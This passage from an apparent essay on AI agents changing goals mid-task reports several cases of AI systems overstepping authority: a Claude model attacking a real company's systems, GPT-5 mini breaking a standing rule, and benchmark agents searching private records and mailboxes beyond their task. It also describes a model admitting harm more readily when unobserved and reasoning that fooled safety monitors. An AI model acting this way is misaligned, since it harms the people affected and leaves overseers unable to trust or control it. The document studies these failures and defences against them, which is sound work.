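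Anthropic had by then rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with the evidence edited. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, clearer signs that the environment was real should have made it less likely to continue. It did acknowledge possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same tool outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

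The same method produced a different result for Claude Opus 4.7. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered attacking it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so its assumption about permission seems to have influenced what it did.

A team could test the rescue robot this way after a mission. If the robot's explanation for turning west was the voice, the team could rerun the model many times from 14:02 with the voice removed. If the model still chose west as often as it did with the voice included, the voice was probably not the reason. This is slower than reading a goal trace and requires a full copy of the context, but it checks the explanation against the model's behaviour.

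It would also help against explanations that are merely persuasive. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. The monitors were programs, so this isn't direct evidence about people, but an engineer with a late map and a confident explanation may be just as easy to convince.

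Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a fluent rationale may increase acceptance of a recommendation without identifying its real basis. They cite research in which chains of thought left out factors that had influenced an answer. They also note that a language model can express confidence and warmth whether or not it is competent. By contrast, a report such as "priority 9" from a hand-written planning agent doesn't make the agent seem more thoughtful than it is.

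### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, explain what Anthropic wants from its general-access models. Anthropic published this version in January 2026 and uses it in training. Several of its provisions apply to changes of goal:

- **Declining:** Claude may decline all or part of a task and needn't give its reasons, but it must be open about the fact that it isn't helping.
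- **Raising concerns:** It should do so before it starts, as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through.
- **Scope:** It should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.
- **Acting alone:** It should prefer raising concerns or declining to any drastic step of its own, and reserve independent action for overwhelming evidence and extremely high stakes.
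- **Reasoning:** Its visible reasoning should reflect the reasoning that really drives its behaviour.

OpenAI's approach relies more on a chain of command. Under the October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. To limit the damage from mistakes, the model should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. OpenAI's 2026 article *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously.

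Askell and Carlsmith leave more to the model's judgement, but the two companies would probably both want the rescue robot to report the voice and let the supervisor decide. If she can't be reached, their advice is less useful, because "Prefer the most cautious action" doesn't settle whether it is more cautious to finish the map or look for the caller. That depends on the probabilities and payoffs in the ask-or-act calculation.

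The advice about surgeons is also of limited use to an agent whose reason to stop comes up during the task. The robot couldn't have raised its concern before it started, because it hadn't yet heard the voice, and by the time it did, the engineer was already relying on the map. If it refused to continue and gave no reason, she couldn't judge whether it was right, although she would know to stop waiting.

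### What the models do

Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on whether agents stay within their authority. The study tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record already in the context is enough to write it. An agent that oversteps also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

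This table shows results for six of the models.

| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% | 53% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

The models that completed the most tasks also overstepped their authority the most. A supervisor choosing an agent by completion rate would pick one of the first three, but Ministral completed more tasks within its authority than any of them. Llama-4-Maverick's low rate of overstepping is not a reason to choose it, because it rarely got far enough in a task to have the opportunity to overstep.

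These figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues designed the shortcuts to be attractive and used trial runs to remove tasks in which agents rarely took them. Some of the limits were also unwritten professional norms, so an agent could exceed them without disobeying its instructions. People who checked a sample of 20 tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them. But at least one model finished 86% of the tasks analysed without overstepping, so most of these violations were avoidable.

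None of the 13 models came from OpenAI, but the coding experiment included OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Its growing tendency to break its standing rule is hard to reconcile with a chain of command. Both companies' rules would allow an agent to read the security warnings and ask the developer whether the rule still applied, but GPT-5 mini made the mistake of deciding that itself.

The security incidents conflict with the constitution more directly. Askell and Carlsmith warned that Claude might convince itself, through a series of plausible steps, that some unusual action was justified, and Anthropic later found something close to this. Training a model on a written rule evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

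### Adding explicit records

In a November 2026 report by the research community on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems (AAMAS), Mirsky and colleagues propose giving language models some of the structure that planning agents already have. The language model would interpret what people say and do. A separate, structured record would store the resulting beliefs, goals and commitments, along with the evidence for each, how uncertain it is and how it has changed. Other components would track who is responsible for what, and use explicit rules to decide when the agent should act, ask, seek authorisation or hand back control.

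Suppose the supervisor radios, "Get the engineer her map, and check with me before you do anything else." The language model would turn this into a goal, a commitment to the engineer, and a limit on the robot's authority. If the model later proposed going west, the system would find the unfinished commitment and the limit, and send the supervisor a question. The engineer could also see that delivering the map was still the robot's official goal.

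The division would also help with an old problem. Designers of planning agents had to write most of the agent's knowledge by hand, and a language model can suggest much of it. But Mirsky and colleagues stress that the formal part is only as reliable as the information it receives. For example, if the model took "anything else" to mean only other mapping jobs, the system would enforce that mistaken limit exactly as given.

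The record also has to control what the agent does. If the language model can send commands straight to the motors, the record may show "map the east wing" while the robot drives west. The recorded goal would be easy to read but wrong, and the engineer might be worse off than if she knew she had no record.

The AAMAS report describes no experiment of its own, and researchers have built only parts of what it proposes. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), a language model suggests actions and a separate executive decides on them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the working models unchanged and trains another agent to watch them and steer them back towards the overall goal when they drift. That agent could also steer a robot away from a survivor, unless it can recognise a good reason to change goals.

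Adding structure can reduce overstepping simply by making an agent less capable. Cao and colleagues tested four of their models in a system that separates planning from execution. The models overstepped less but also completed far fewer tasks within their authority.

Checks on actions have done better in Anthropic's tests. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the security incidents. A filter that already blocks dangerous actions in the company's coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents the company studied in depth. A similar filter could stop the rescue robot from entering a forbidden corridor, but the engineer couldn't use it to find out whether the robot was still working on her map.
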